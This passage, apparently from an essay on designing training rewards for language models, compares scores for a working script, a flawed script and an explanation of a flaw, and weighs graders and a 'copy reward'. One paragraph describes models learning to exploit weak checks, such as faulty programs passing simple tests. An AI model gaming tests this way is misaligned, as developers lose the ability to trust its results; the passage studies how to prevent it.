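| A: script that runs | 0.30 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Script with a typing error | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| B: explanation of the flaw | 0.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

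(B passes the first check because it contains no script, and the second because it identifies the problem.)

Running the script removes the typing error, but A still scores 0.21 more than B, so training would favour A as strongly as before. Only the second check puts B above A, and whoever writes it must anticipate that a user might ask for a bad plan.

A model can also learn to exploit a weak check during training, as Wen and colleagues found with faulty programs that passed simple tests. A copy reward would give such a program further credit for looking ready to use. Hidden tests that change between rounds of training would make the check harder to exploit.

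Many requests have answers that can't be checked with a test. A language model could grade these answers against written criteria, as one does for GitHub's edit suggestions, though it may also be biased towards certain formats. Where no reliable check exists, a developer could use the copy reward only to compare answers of the same kind. The reward could then favour the clearer of two scripts or the better of two draft emails, while a separate reward covered whether to give the user a script at all.
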